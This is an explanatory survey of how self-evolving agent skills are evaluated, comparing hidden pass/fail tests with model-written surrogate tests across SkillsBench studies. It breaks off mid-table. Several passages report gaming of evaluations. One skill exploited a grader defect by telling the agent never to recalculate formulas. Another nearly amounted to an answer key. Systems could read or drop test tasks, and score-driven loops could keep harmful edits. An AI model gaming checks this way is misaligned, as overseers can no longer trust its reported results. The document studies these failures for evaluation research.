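# Surrogate feedback and hidden pass/fail tests in evaluating self-evolving agent skills

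## Agent skills and the two ways of testing them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands, editing files and calling other programs, inside software called a harness. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that the agent reads before it attempts a task. People wrote the first skills by hand, but researchers now also have models write and revise their own, which is called skill evolution. This requires a way to test whether a revision made the skill better. One way is to run the task's real tests and give the model the result without showing it the tests. The other is to have a second model write substitute tests and explain what failed. Many systems use both, and researchers disagree about how to divide the work between them.

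### What a skill contains

The format for agent skills comes from *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a post by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. Everything else is optional. Anthropic's example is a skill for filling in PDF forms, which Claude could not do directly. In simplified form, it consists of an instruction file on working with PDFs and a Python script that extracts a PDF's form fields.

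At startup, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills. If a user asks about a PDF form, the agent opens the relevant skill's SKILL.md file and follows a pointer to a further page on forms. It can then run the skill's script without loading the script or the PDF into its context, which is the text a model can see while it works. The script gives the same answer every time, whereas a model reading the form itself may not.

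That script alone would be a tool: one function with a fixed interface. The skill adds when to use it, what order to do things in, and when the job is finished. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, whereas a skill can be removed by deleting its folder, which returns the agent to its earlier state. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) prefers skills to retraining because they take few resources, people can read them, and one model can use a skill that another model wrote.

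### One round of skill evolution

In each round, the generator, which is the model session in charge of the skill, writes a version of it. An executor, the agent that does the task, reads that version and makes one complete attempt, called a rollout. The output is then tested, and the generator edits the skill based on the result before the next round begins. The model weights do not change.

*Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small accounting task. The skill has four instructions: read each order's currency, settle the total in US dollars, round to cents, and subtract any refunds. The executor opened the order file, found every order in euros, concluded that none needed converting, and reported a total of EUR 48,213.07, which failed the test.

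A fail result alone doesn't show which of the four instructions to revise. The currency conversion instruction was correct, but the executor hadn't applied it. A generator can find this by reading the log of the run, and the revised instruction requires conversion even when all orders share one currency. With only the result, the generator could as easily have rewritten the rounding rule.

### One task under both kinds of test

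*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind much of this research, describes a task in which an agent must identify a particular earthquake and compute its distance from the nearest plate boundary. In one attempt, the agent got the earthquake's location, magnitude and time right. It also used the right formula for distance on a sphere, but with a wrong boundary coordinate. It answered 3,562 km, while the correct distance was 3,878 km and the tests allow an error of 0.01 km.

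The attempt failed because it passed only seven of the eight hidden tests. These tests belong to the benchmark, the generator has no access to them, and their result counts as the truth. The verdict is 1 if every assertion holds and 0 otherwise. Papers on skill evolution call the tests the ground-truth oracle, but SkillsBench uses "oracle" for its reference solution. In the strictest set-ups, the generator would receive only the verdict, not the number of tests passed or the fact that distance was the problem.

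A surrogate verifier is a separate model session that writes its own tests to stand in for the hidden ones. It works from the task instruction, the input files and the agent's output. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), for example, it cannot read the skill or the generator's reasoning, to avoid inheriting the generator's mistakes. For the earthquake task, it might check the magnitude against the data and recompute the distance. If m of its K assertions hold, the score is m/K, and each failure comes with an explanation. This feedback is dense, since a good surrogate could report that the distance is off by 316 km and that the boundary coordinate looks wrong.

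The surrogate could also choose the same wrong coordinate as the agent, which is a real possibility because the surrogate is often another session of the same model. Its tests would then pass work that the hidden tests fail, an error called a false pass. A false alarm is the opposite error, as when a surrogate rejects a correct answer over a formatting rule that wasn't part of the task.

Getting a verdict from hidden tests also takes money and time. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), an independent rerun of the benchmark, reports an average cost per attempt of $0.06 to $4.77 and an average time of 49 seconds to about 20 minutes, depending on the model. A surrogate also needs an output to inspect, so the skill still has to be run. The surrogate's stronger advantages are that it gives detailed feedback and can work where nobody has written hidden tests, which Yan and colleagues expect to be common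 outside benchmarks.

### SkillsBench

Li and colleagues published the first version of SkillsBench in February 2026. The current version, 1.1, has 87 tasks, which reviewers chose from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. The tasks include building Excel pivot tables, comparing hedge fund filings and scheduling factory machines around maintenance. Each task has a human-written instruction, a sealed software environment, a reference solution and a set of tests. Reviewers admit a task only if its reference solution passes every test.

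The tests are deterministic, so the same output always gets the same result, and no language model is involved in grading. Most tasks have fewer than ten tests. Each task also comes with human-written skills, known in the benchmark as curated skills. The rules forbid including the task's file names, constants or expected outputs in these skills, because a skill could then simply give the answer.

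The main comparison tests each agent on each task with and without these skills. For version 1.1, Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times per task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 attempts. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. In the first version, which used older models and 84 evaluated tasks, the average rose from 24.3% to 40.6%. The pass rate without skills was therefore almost ten points higher in version 1.1, while the gain from human-written skills had hardly changed.

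The effect varied a lot between tasks. On one task, which involved finding stations at risk of flooding, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% once agents had a skill naming the standard US method for estimating flood frequency. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skill than without it. Li and colleagues read the logs of such cases and found skills that led the agent to follow a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach it would have taken on its own, or relied on software it could not debug.

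Vals AI's results of 19 November 2026 are more recent and cover 36 entries. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads with 69.8% with skills, and the ten gains that Vals AI lists range from 17.6 to 25.4 points. Some entries overlap with those of Li and colleagues, which gives a rough idea of how much a score can vary between laboratories. With skills, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness scored 66.5% in the original study and 62.6% at Vals AI, while Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenHands harness rose from 54.1% to 59.2%. A lead of three or four points for one method of skill evolution over another, measured in different laboratories, is therefore not good evidence that the method is better.

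The benefit of human-written skills may be smaller in ordinary use. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, points out that contributors wrote the skills alongside their own tasks. One skill for hedge fund filings has a script for comparing the second and third quarters of 2025, exactly the quarters in the task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) raises the related objection that most evidence on skills comes from settings where somebody has already picked the right skill for the agent.

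Evaluating Evals' more relevant criticism here is that deterministic tests rule out work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as assessing whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. Findings from SkillsBench about surrogates and hidden tests therefore come only from tasks with checkable answers. The benchmark also scores the finished skill, not how it was revised. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, found no benchmark that follows a skill through several rounds of feedback, so each research group has had to add its own procedure.

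### Skills written in one attempt

SkillsBench has a third condition, in which the model writes a skill for the task before any attempt and gets no feedback on it. If this worked, there would be little need to evolve skills. In the first version, it lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points across five combinations of model and harness. Several groups have since run their own variants on SkillsBench tasks.

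| Study | Model | No skill | One-attempt skill | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first version | GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% | −5.6 |
| Li and colleagues, first version | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% | +1.4 |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 32.2% | +7.2 |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.5% | 23.9% | −1.6 |
| Li and colleagues, version 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | −8.1 |
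| Li and colleagues, version 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | −11.3 |
| Li and colleagues, version 1.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | −11.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 44.8% | 40.2% | −4.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 39.1% | +2.3 |
| Tan and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.2% | 34.5% | −5.7 |

Seven of the ten changes are negative, but the direction varies between studies. GPT-5.2 did worse in one study and better in another, and Opus 4.6 did the reverse. Skills written in one attempt seem to give no average benefit, though it is less clear whether they do harm.

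The large losses in version 1.1 are hard to interpret as evidence of harm. Li and colleagues audited logs from 12 of these attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's harness, and found that the agent never opened the skill in 10 of them. The content of an unread file cannot lower a score by 11 points, so something else about the procedure must account for much of the drop on those two harnesses. On Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, writing the skill sometimes interfered with the task. One agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill, saved it in a temporary folder, and ran out of room before submitting anything.

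Some of the skills that agents did read were wrong. For a task on computing the mass of a scanned 3D object, the model wrote a skill that gave the scan's coordinates as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The executors ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill includes a warning against this assumption. Ten days after the runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the hidden tests to accept the millimetre reading as well.

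The clearest success was also suspicious, because the executor passed using something close to an answer key for one web page. The task was to fix a page whose elements shift around, and the model wrote its skill inside the environment where the tests would later run. The skill named the page's faulty components and listed every element that the tests check. A skill that a model revises repeatedly on a single task could become similarly specific to that task.

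Feedback is the obvious way to correct a wrong assumption like the one about millimetres, because running the skill produces an absurd mass that reveals the error. Tan and colleagues started with one-attempt skills, which solved 35 of 87 tasks with GPT-5.5, and gave each failure further rounds of revision. The total rose to between 52 and 59, depending on the method, though some of the gain came from having more attempts.

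### Comparing scores across papers

The papers use different sets of SkillsBench tasks. Zhang and colleagues report on 85 tasks, SkillRevise, a rival method, was tested on an early snapshot of 86, and Tan and colleagues use the 87 in version 1.1. The 86-task and 87-task sets differ more than their sizes suggest, because only 79 tasks appear in both, and some of those changed their instructions, skills or environments in between. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) starts from 87 tasks and drops five with unreliable environments, leaving 82.

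Without any skill, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 30.6% in the first SkillsBench study and 25.5% in the study by Yan and colleagues. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and the useful comparisons are those that one group made on one set of tasks.

### Four views and four disputes

Researchers hold roughly four views on how to use surrogate feedback and hidden tests. Some think the hidden-test verdict is enough if the generator also reads a record of the run. Others want surrogate tests to guide repairs and hidden tests to decide when a skill is finished. Others would train the surrogate until its judgements agree with the hidden tests, and still others think skills can improve without any hidden tests during revision. The choice depends on whether surrogate feedback raises the true pass rate, how often surrogate and hidden tests disagree, whether long revision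 against a surrogate makes its approval less reliable, and how reliable a single hidden-test pass is.

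## The view that hidden-test verdicts and a reading of the run are enough

Some researchers see no need for a second model that writes substitute tests. In their view, the hidden tests already determine whether a skill works and the log of the run shows what the executor did, so a capable generator can work out how to improve the skill. Some of their methods give the generator only the log and a pass or fail, while others add the correct answer or the checks that failed.

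### Why the verdict has the last word

Hidden tests exist before the skill does, so the generator cannot raise its score by changing what counts as success. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes how a self-improving system with access to its own evaluation can read the test tasks or drop the ones it fails. Either action raises the score without improving any skill, and the run looks just like a successful one. The EvoSkill v2 system therefore fixes its list of tasks before the first skill exists and sends only training material to the generator's machine.

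The hidden-test verdict is also independent of the generator. In the earthquake task, a wrong boundary coordinate in the skill could get into a surrogate's tests, but it cannot get into the hidden tests. The verdict also measures whether the finished work is correct, which is what a user wants. Someone who needs the distance to a plate boundary isn't helped by an agent that reports the wrong distance, even if it used the right formula.

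All this assumes that the tests are good. The grader for SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark in which agents edit real Excel workbooks, used to read the value stored beside each formula without recalculating it. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 found this defect and wrote a skill telling the agent to repair the formula text and never recalculate. Huang and colleagues then changed the grader to recalculate every formula. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, some tasks count as successes only if the agent completes a harmful objective, so a system that keeps whatever raises its score can keep a harmful edit. These cases are a reason to check the tests before a run, but they don't show that tests written by a model would be any better.

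### How little one verdict contains

As the accounting task showed, a fail doesn't identify which of a skill's instructions to change. Information theory puts a limit on how much any verdict can contain. If a skill passes with probability p, a verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The average information from a pass/fail verdict is highest when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, where it equals one bit. Skills that need a lot of revision usually pass much less often than that. For a skill that passes 5% of the time, the average is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits. Most of this comes from the rare pass, which provides 4.32 bits. The generator nearly always gets a fail, which provides about 0.07 bits.

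Five independent attempts with this skill will all fail 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If a revision doubles the pass rate to 10%, five attempts will still all fail 59% of the time, so the verdicts will probably give the generator no sign of the improvement. Identifying one faulty instruction among four takes two bits, or at least seven verdicts at 0.29 bits each. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that none of the variation in results is due to the executor's luck.

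Luck matters more on some tasks than on others. Huang and colleagues ran every training and validation task three times with each version of a skill. On SpreadsheetBench v2, the agent passed some attempts and failed others on between 7% and 21% of tasks. On τ³-bench banking, where the agent plays a bank's customer-service worker, the range was 16% to 53%. But many failures repeat. Of the held-out spreadsheet tasks that the agent failed at least once without a skill, it failed about nine in ten on all three attempts. Some of these repeated failures could be due to a missing instruction, which a generator can supply.

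Each verdict also requires a full rollout. *SkillRevise* (2026), which presents a method for repairing skills one task at a time, reports an average repair time of 540 seconds per SkillsBench task. Writing the revisions took 55.5 seconds of that time, and running the revised skills took the rest.

### Reading the run

*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains why skill evolution can work despite such sparse verdicts. It starts from zeroth-order optimisation, a family of methods for improving a function when we can evaluate it but cannot calculate its slope. Skill evolution has the same form because nobody can differentiate a page of instructions, so the generator has to try a version and see how it scores.

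In ordinary zeroth-order optimisation, the optimiser receives only a score. A rollout also produces a log of the executor's commands, the error messages it received and the reasons it gave for its choices. Shen and colleagues compare the generator's work to debugging a program. On this account, the generator uses the log to find out what to change and needs the verdict only to check whether the change worked.

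They tried this in a pilot study. They saved the logs from one batch of runs by GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and told the coding agent GitHub Copilot to find recurring failures and patch the skill. The patches went untested until the final evaluation. On LiveMathematicianBench, a set of mathematics questions, and DocVQA, a set of questions about document images, this one round of editing beat four full passes of a much more elaborate method, SkillOpt. On spreadsheet tasks, however, the edited skill did worse than the original. Copilot had made changes that looked reasonable from the logs but were harmful in practice.

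A log is also less useful to a reader who shares the executor's mistake. In the scanned-object task, a generator that also treated the coordinates as millimetres would find nothing wrong in the log, though the failing verdict would at least show that there was an error.

### Small edits and a held-out gate

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from verdicts by pooling them. It evolves one skill for a family of tasks. In each step, the executor attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill. A separate model, acting as the generator, then reads the logs in groups of eight, with failures and successes in different groups. It looks for missing or faulty rules in the failures and for behaviour worth keeping in the successes.

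Each proposal adds, deletes or replaces a piece of text. The generator merges the proposals, ranks them by expected usefulness, and applies only the top few. The default limit is four edits in an early step, gradually falling to two. Yang and colleagues limit the edits because a complete rewrite can erase rules that were working, and because earlier steps can inform later ones better if the skill stays recognizable between them.

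The executor then tries the revised skill on a separate set of selection tasks, and SkillOpt accepts it only if it scores strictly higher than the current version. SkillOpt records each rejected edit and the drop in score, which helps the generator avoid proposing it again. After each full pass through the training tasks, called an epoch, the generator also compares how the old and new skills did on the same 20 tasks and writes longer-term advice. The reported score comes from a third set of tasks not used in any of these steps.

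Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt on 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, and it matched or beat every rival method on all of them. With GPT-5.5 and no agent harness, the average over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%. The finished GPT-5.5 skills for these benchmarks each contained only one to four edits that had passed the gate, and the LiveMathematicianBench score rose from 37.6% to 66.9% with just one.

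It is less clear which parts of SkillOpt are responsible. Removing the edit limit lowered scores by 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0 points on the three benchmarks where Yang and colleagues tried it, but a limit of 16 edits did about as well as a limit of four. The four-edit setting appears in two of their comparisons, apparently with the same configuration, and scores 56.5% on LiveMathematicianBench in one and 61.3% in the other. A loss of four points could therefore be chance. Yang and colleagues credit the gate with keeping out harmful edits, which is plausible given the spreadsheet result in the Copilot pilot, but they report no ablation that removes the gate.

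*AtomSearch* (2026) takes the idea of small edits further. Its generator compares failed runs with successful ones and proposes a single edit each time. The system scores the resulting skill on held-out tasks and keeps a tree of versions to guide its search. Testing one edit at a time makes it easier to trace a change in score to its cause, although each score still measures the whole skill, including all earlier edits.

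After their pilot, Shen and colleagues removed most of SkillOpt's components to make SkillOpt-Lite. It keeps the gate but drops the grouped reading of logs, the list of rejected edits and the comparison after each epoch. A coding agent decides which log files to open, looks for failures that recur across tasks, and writes a small patch. Across five models and six benchmarks, SkillOpt-Lite scored higher than SkillOpt in 23 of 30 comparisons, tied in three and scored lower in four. Its largest advantages were on spreadsheets and mathematics. With GPT-5.4, it scored 79.4% on spreadsheet tasks, against 61.5% for SkillOpt.

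This comparison supports the claim that a good reader of logs needs little besides a gate. However, the coding agent could search the logs with file tools, while SkillOpt's generator answers only from the text in its prompt. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of a simpler method from that of better tools.

### How far to trust the gate

A gate is more reliable when it uses more validation tasks. Shen and colleagues point out that the error in a validation score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound, gives a 95% margin of about 30 percentage points either way with 20 tasks and about 10 with 200. The margin grows if the system compares many candidates on the same tasks. The original splits for LiveMathematicianBench and OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, had only 10 to 20 validation tasks,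 so Shen and colleagues enlarged them.

Huang and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they ran SkillOpt and SkillBoost, another method with a gate. In the runs they examined, every rejection was decided by two tasks or fewer. In one case, SkillOpt rejected a skill that had passed 17 of 57 validation tasks because the current one had passed 19. In Huang and colleagues' own runs, between five and nine of those 57 tasks passed on some of three attempts and failed on others, so running the tasks again could easily have reversed the decision.

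EvoSkill v2 has no gate for this reason. It accepts every version the generator writes and runs each training task three times, so that the generator can tell a repeated failure from an unlucky one. The generator is one continuous session that keeps all its earlier skills, logs and notes. If an edit makes the skill worse, the generator can see this in the next round of runs and undo the edit. Choosing the version with the best validation score would have produced a worse spreadsheet skill, with 111 passes in 312 held-out attempts instead of 126. In the only other run where this rule would have selected a different version, it would have gained one pass.

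The failed spreadsheet edit in the Copilot pilot is not strong evidence against this. Copilot edited the skill once and received no results afterward, whereas the EvoSkill v2 generator received results for every revision except its last. Both cases suggest that an edit needs a later test. It is still disputed whether one noisy score should be enough to discard the edit.

The case is stronger for the other half of SkillOpt's gate, the requirement that skills be checked on tasks the generator has not worked on. In the EvoSkill v2 spreadsheet run, the number of training tasks passed on all three attempts rose from 10 to 36 out of 57 after two revisions, but the number of validation tasks rose only from 5 to 10 out of 57. Training verdicts alone would have greatly overstated how good the skill was.

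### Adding the correct answer

The first *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026), which some of the same researchers built, gives the generator much more than one bit of feedback. It divides the generator's job between two models. The Proposer reads the log of a failed run, the agent's answer and the correct answer, then suggests a new skill or a change to an existing one. The other model turns the suggestion into a skill folder. The correct answers are meant to help with diagnosis and should not end up in the skill itself.

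OfficeQA shows why giving the generator the correct answer helps. Its source documents are about 89,000 pages of Treasury bulletins, full of tables. A generator given only a fail verdict has to find the error somewhere in the agent's long search. If it also has the correct figure, it can look for that figure and perhaps find it one cell away from the one the agent copied. EvoSkill wrote one skill that makes the agent verify each number it takes from a table, because agents had been reading adjacent cells and confusing similar measures.

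EvoSkill also relies on held-out scores. It keeps a small set of its best versions and adds a new one only if the set has room or the new version beats the weakest one on validation questions. On OfficeQA, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 60.6% to 65.8% in the best single run, and to 67.9% when the researchers merged skills from several runs. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, it rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

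Since the test questions were new to the generator, leaked answers cannot explain these gains. A skill from SealQA, used unchanged, also raised accuracy on a different search benchmark, BrowseComp, from 43.5% to 48.8%. But the OfficeQA validation set had only 17 questions, so one question moved the score by almost six points. Each OfficeQA configuration also ran just once.

### Adding the failed checks

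SkillRevise works on one task at a time, so it cannot average over a family of tasks. It uses the details of the failure instead. In one SkillsBench task, an agent has to speed up a shopping website. With the first version of the skill, the checkout took 916 milliseconds, above the limit of 800, while the checks on the interface and other pages passed.

SkillRevise turns this into a diagnosis that covers what the tests require, what failed and why, and what already works and must not change. In the main experiments, ordinary code assembles the diagnosis without calling a model. The generator then consults a list of seven general repair principles, edits the skill, and has it run again. For the shopping website, the next version, which passed, instructed the executor to measure the slow request, make the smallest fix that would help, and preserve the page elements that the tests use.

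The method allows three revisions, stops at the first pass and returns the best version it has tried. With GPT-5.5, it solved 53 of 86 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 31 without a skill and 35 with the initial skill. *SkillRevise* also reports what happened when parts of the method were missing:

| Version of SkillRevise | Tasks solved (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 53 |
| Free rewriting in place of structured edits | 52 |
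| No repair principles | 45 |
| No record of what already worked | 42 |
| Test feedback and free rewriting only | 33 |
| No diagnosis | 28 |

The version with only test feedback and free rewriting had the same number of rounds as the full method but did slightly worse than the initial skills. More detail about the failure was therefore enough only when it separated what to fix from what to keep. Once it did, how the generator wrote the edit made little difference.

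The figure of 28 is odd, though, because the initial skills solved 35 tasks before any revision, and the method stops at the first pass and keeps its best version. Some parts of the diagnosis cannot have helped much. It attached the label "context pollution" to 207 of 208 skill versions, so that label cannot distinguish one failure from another. The benefit more likely came from the specific failed and passed checks.

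The more of this detail a generator gets about the tests, the easier it is to write a skill that passes them and does little else. *SkillRevise* acknowledges that sparse, flaky or misaligned tests can lead to such skills. A manual audit of a sample of its finished skills found no direct answers in them.

### What the extra detail is worth

Neither EvoSkill nor SkillRevise tests whether a verdict and a log are enough, because both provide more than that. Huang and colleagues tested this directly by running three methods twice on each of two benchmarks, once with detailed information about failures and once with only a pass or fail for each training attempt. The generator could read the log in both cases.

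The detailed information differed between methods. On spreadsheets, SkillOpt was given every wrong cell along with its correct value, SkillBoost was given the first wrong cell, and EvoSkill v2 could open the complete expected workbook. The table shows how many held-out attempts passed with the finished skills.

| Method | Spreadsheets, detailed | Spreadsheets, pass or fail | Banking, detailed | Banking, pass or fail |
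|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 81 | 81 | 26 | 26 |
| SkillBoost | 101 | 85 | 36 | 23 |
| SkillOpt | 102 | 107 | 43 | 37 |
| EvoSkill v2 | 126 | 105 | 48 | 41 |
| Total attempts | 312 | 312 | 93 | 93 |

SkillOpt and EvoSkill v2 both did clearly better than no skill when they had only verdicts and logs. EvoSkill v2 kept a little over half of the gain it had made with detailed information on spreadsheets, and about two-thirds on banking. SkillOpt's skill passed five more of the 312 spreadsheet attempts than it had with detailed information, but that difference is probably chance. SkillBoost lost most of its gain on spreadsheets and did worse than no skill on banking.

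The quality of the generator seems to matter more when it has less information. The generator in the table was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Huang and colleagues repeated the banking experiment with a less capable model, Claude Haiku 5.5, writing the skills for EvoSkill v2. With detailed information, Haiku's skills passed 46 attempts, compared with 48 for Sonnet's. With only pass or fail, they passed 33, compared with 41 for Sonnet's. Each figure comes from a single run of skill evolution, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the results support a moderate version of the view, that a strong generator can make real progress with verdicts and logs but would usually do better with better feedback.

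### Labelling each instruction

SkillPlumber, the method Tan and colleagues propose, gets its extra detail from the run instead of the tests. It is based on code coverage, a measure of which lines of a program a test has executed. A model first breaks the skill down into instructions, each with a condition and a behaviour, such as "if there are refunds, subtract them". A second model, the coverage judge, reads the log and labels every instruction. The label is "follow" if the condition came up and the executor did what the instruction required, "not-follow" if it came up and the executor did something else, and "not covered" if it never clearly came up.

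The judge sees the skill, the public task and the log, but not the verdict or other test feedback, so it can't infer from a failure that the executor must have ignored something. It leaves explaining the failure and proposing a fix to the generator, which Tan and colleagues call the root cause analysis agent. Each label raises a different question for the generator. In the accounting task, where the executor reported a total in euros, the labels were as follows.

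| Instruction | Label | Question for the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Read each order's currency | Follow | Is the instruction itself wrong or incomplete? |
| Settle the total in US dollars | Not-follow | Would following it have helped, and why did the executor not do so? |
| Round to cents | Follow | Is the instruction itself wrong or incomplete? |
| Subtract any refunds | Not covered | Does this situation matter for the task? |

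The judge attached the not-follow label to step 34 of the run, where the executor decided not to convert the total. The generator therefore clarified the rule instead of replacing it. If the executor had converted the total and still failed, the instruction would probably have been wrong, and clearer wording would not have helped.

The generator also looks for guidance that the skill lacks, since a missing instruction can't have a label. It can disagree with the judge if the log supports a different reading. With each revision, it records the suspected cause of the failure and the expected effect of the change, then compares this prediction with the result of the next run. A fresh executor runs each new version, for up to five rounds. Revision ends earlier if a run passes or the generator finds no further edit worth making. Another model collects lessons from finished tasks for use on later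 ones.

Tan and colleagues tested the labels on the 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its initial skill. SkillPlumber recovered 24 of them. The same generator recovered 19 without the labels, although it had the complete logs, the test feedback and the same number of rounds. It solved seven tasks only with labels and two only without them. If the labels made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive. The gap remained when they reran the finished skills.

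There is firmer evidence that the labels change what the generator edits. In the first round, both versions started from the same skills and the same logs. With labels, the generator edited 52% of the lines that the executor had not followed, compared with 25% without them. For lines that the executor had followed, the edit rate was about the same in both versions. Each version still recovered 13 tasks in that round. The advantage from labels appeared only in later rounds, when they also covered the generator's own earlier edits.

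Using the labels also takes more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). With them, SkillPlumber used 285.9 million tokens to revise these skills, not counting the test runs, compared with 189.9 million without them. The five additional repairs therefore took about 19 million tokens each, roughly twice the average for a repair without labels.

These labels are dense feedback, but they don't predict the verdict. An executor can follow every instruction and still fail because an instruction is wrong or the skill leaves out a necessary step. It can also ignore an unhelpful instruction and pass. In the failed runs that led to SkillPlumber's edits, the executor followed about four lines for every one it didn't. SkillPlumber never treats good labels as a sign of a likely pass, and it runs the hidden tests after every revision, an average of 3.3 times for each of the 52 tasks.

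## The view that surrogate tests should guide repair and hidden tests should decide

SkillPlumber runs the hidden tests after every revision. Zhang and colleagues' CoEvoSkills runs them only after a skill has passed every test written by a surrogate verifier. Until then, the generator repairs the skill using the surrogate's explanations of what went wrong. The hidden tests determine whether the skill is finished, and the generator receives only the pass/fail result.

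Zhang and colleagues want to give the generator more feedback than a pass/fail verdict without revealing the hidden tests. SkillRevise risks revealing them when it includes failed hidden checks in its diagnosis. A surrogate can explain failures in detail without this risk because it has no access to the hidden tests.

### What the generator and the verifier can see

The generator in CoEvoSkills starts by reading the task instruction, a general guide to writing skills, and any reference documents that come with the task. It writes a SKILL.md file and a set of small Python functions, then calls those functions to do the task. It works in one long conversation, so it can consult old failure reports when making later revisions.

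The generator therefore also executes the skill while repairing it, so the skill might work only because the generator remembers something it never wrote down. The prompt includes several instructions to prevent this. The generator must produce all its output by calling the skill's functions, and it may not correct an output file by hand. If it works around a bug during the task, it must write the fix back into the skill. It must also copy the rules it needs from the reference documents into the skill, because a later agent may not have those documents.

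The surrogate verifier receives only the task instruction, the output files and its own earlier test script. Zhang and colleagues call this information isolation and intend it to prevent confirmation bias.

Isolation stops only the errors that would reach the verifier through the generator's text. Zhang and colleagues describe the surrogate's tests as conditionally independent of the generator's internal state. This is correct in a narrow sense, since the generator can influence the tests only through its output, but two sessions of the same model can make the same mistake separately. Isolation also makes diagnosis harder. A verifier that finds a wrong number in a file can't see which line of the skill produced it, so its diagnosis is partly a guess.

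### The repair loop

After the generator produces output files, the verifier writes a script of deterministic assertions about them. The surrogate score is the share of assertions that hold. Every assertion has equal weight, so a missing column header lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. The equal weighting has little effect in CoEvoSkills, because only a perfect score leads to the hidden tests.

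If the score is below 1, the verifier writes a failure report with the result of each assertion, an analysis of the underlying cause, and suggestions for revising the skill. The generator reads the report, edits the skill and does the task again.

The tests stay fixed during these repairs, so a rise from 5 passing assertions to 12 reflects a change in the output, and the verifier cannot loosen the tests to let a skill pass. However, mistaken tests stay fixed too. The published algorithm has no step in which the generator can dispute a test, so it has to keep changing the skill until the test passes or the retries run out.

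### Escalation and the single bit

When every surrogate assertion passes, the system gives the skill to a separate agent, which redoes the whole task in a fresh copy of the task environment. This agent is Claude Code for skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex for skills written by GPT-5.2. The hidden tests check the files from this new run, not the files the surrogate approved, so a skill can fail because its method is wrong or because the new agent could not use it properly.

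If all the hidden tests pass, the system returns the skill and stops. Otherwise, it adds a single "fail" bit to the generator's conversation. The prompt instructs the generator to treat this as an opaque status and not to assume it knows anything about the tests.

The system uses more than one bit, since it records the score from each hidden-test round and returns the highest-scoring version if none passes. Zhang and colleagues list "No GT supervision" (GT stands for ground truth) among the method's advantages on their project page. The generator gets no test content, but the hidden tests still provide a good deal of supervision, because they determine when to stop, when the surrogate has to write harder tests, and which skill to keep if none passes.

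When the hidden tests reject a skill that passed the surrogate tests, the verifier rewrites its test suite to be more varied and demanding. It again uses only the task instruction, the output files and its previous tests, none of which identifies the missed error. According to the algorithm, the system then runs the same skill against the new tests. If the skill fails, repairs resume; otherwise, it goes back to the hidden tests unchanged.

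Zhang and colleagues do not discuss a weakness in this step. The verifier writes its stronger tests after inspecting the files from the generator's own run, but the files that failed the hidden tests came from the fresh agent's run. If the generator understood an ambiguous instruction correctly and the fresh agent misread it, the generator's files would be correct, and the verifier would have no evidence of the failure it is supposed to catch. It could easily add requirements that the task doesn't have.

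The system allows five hidden-test rounds and 15 repair retries for each task, and revision ends when either runs out. Under the published algorithm, this permits at most 19 passes through the loop and 24 runs of the skill, 19 by the generator and five by fresh agents. The generator's conversation is also limited to 70% of the model's context window. Most tasks finish well before these limits.

### Six rounds on an exoplanet's period

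Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a task from astronomy. The agent must find a planet's orbital period from the TESS space telescope's measurements of its star's brightness. The star dims slightly whenever the planet passes in front of it, and the period is the time between these dips. The star's brightness also varies as the star rotates, so the skill first has to remove this variation, a step called detrending.

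The four hidden tests check the accuracy of the period, the format of the answer, its precision to five decimal places, and whether the agent has reported an alias, such as half or double the true period.

| Round | Surrogate tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 15 | Not run | Errors in format and logic |
| 2 | 15 of 15 | Not run | Held back by an incomplete checklist |
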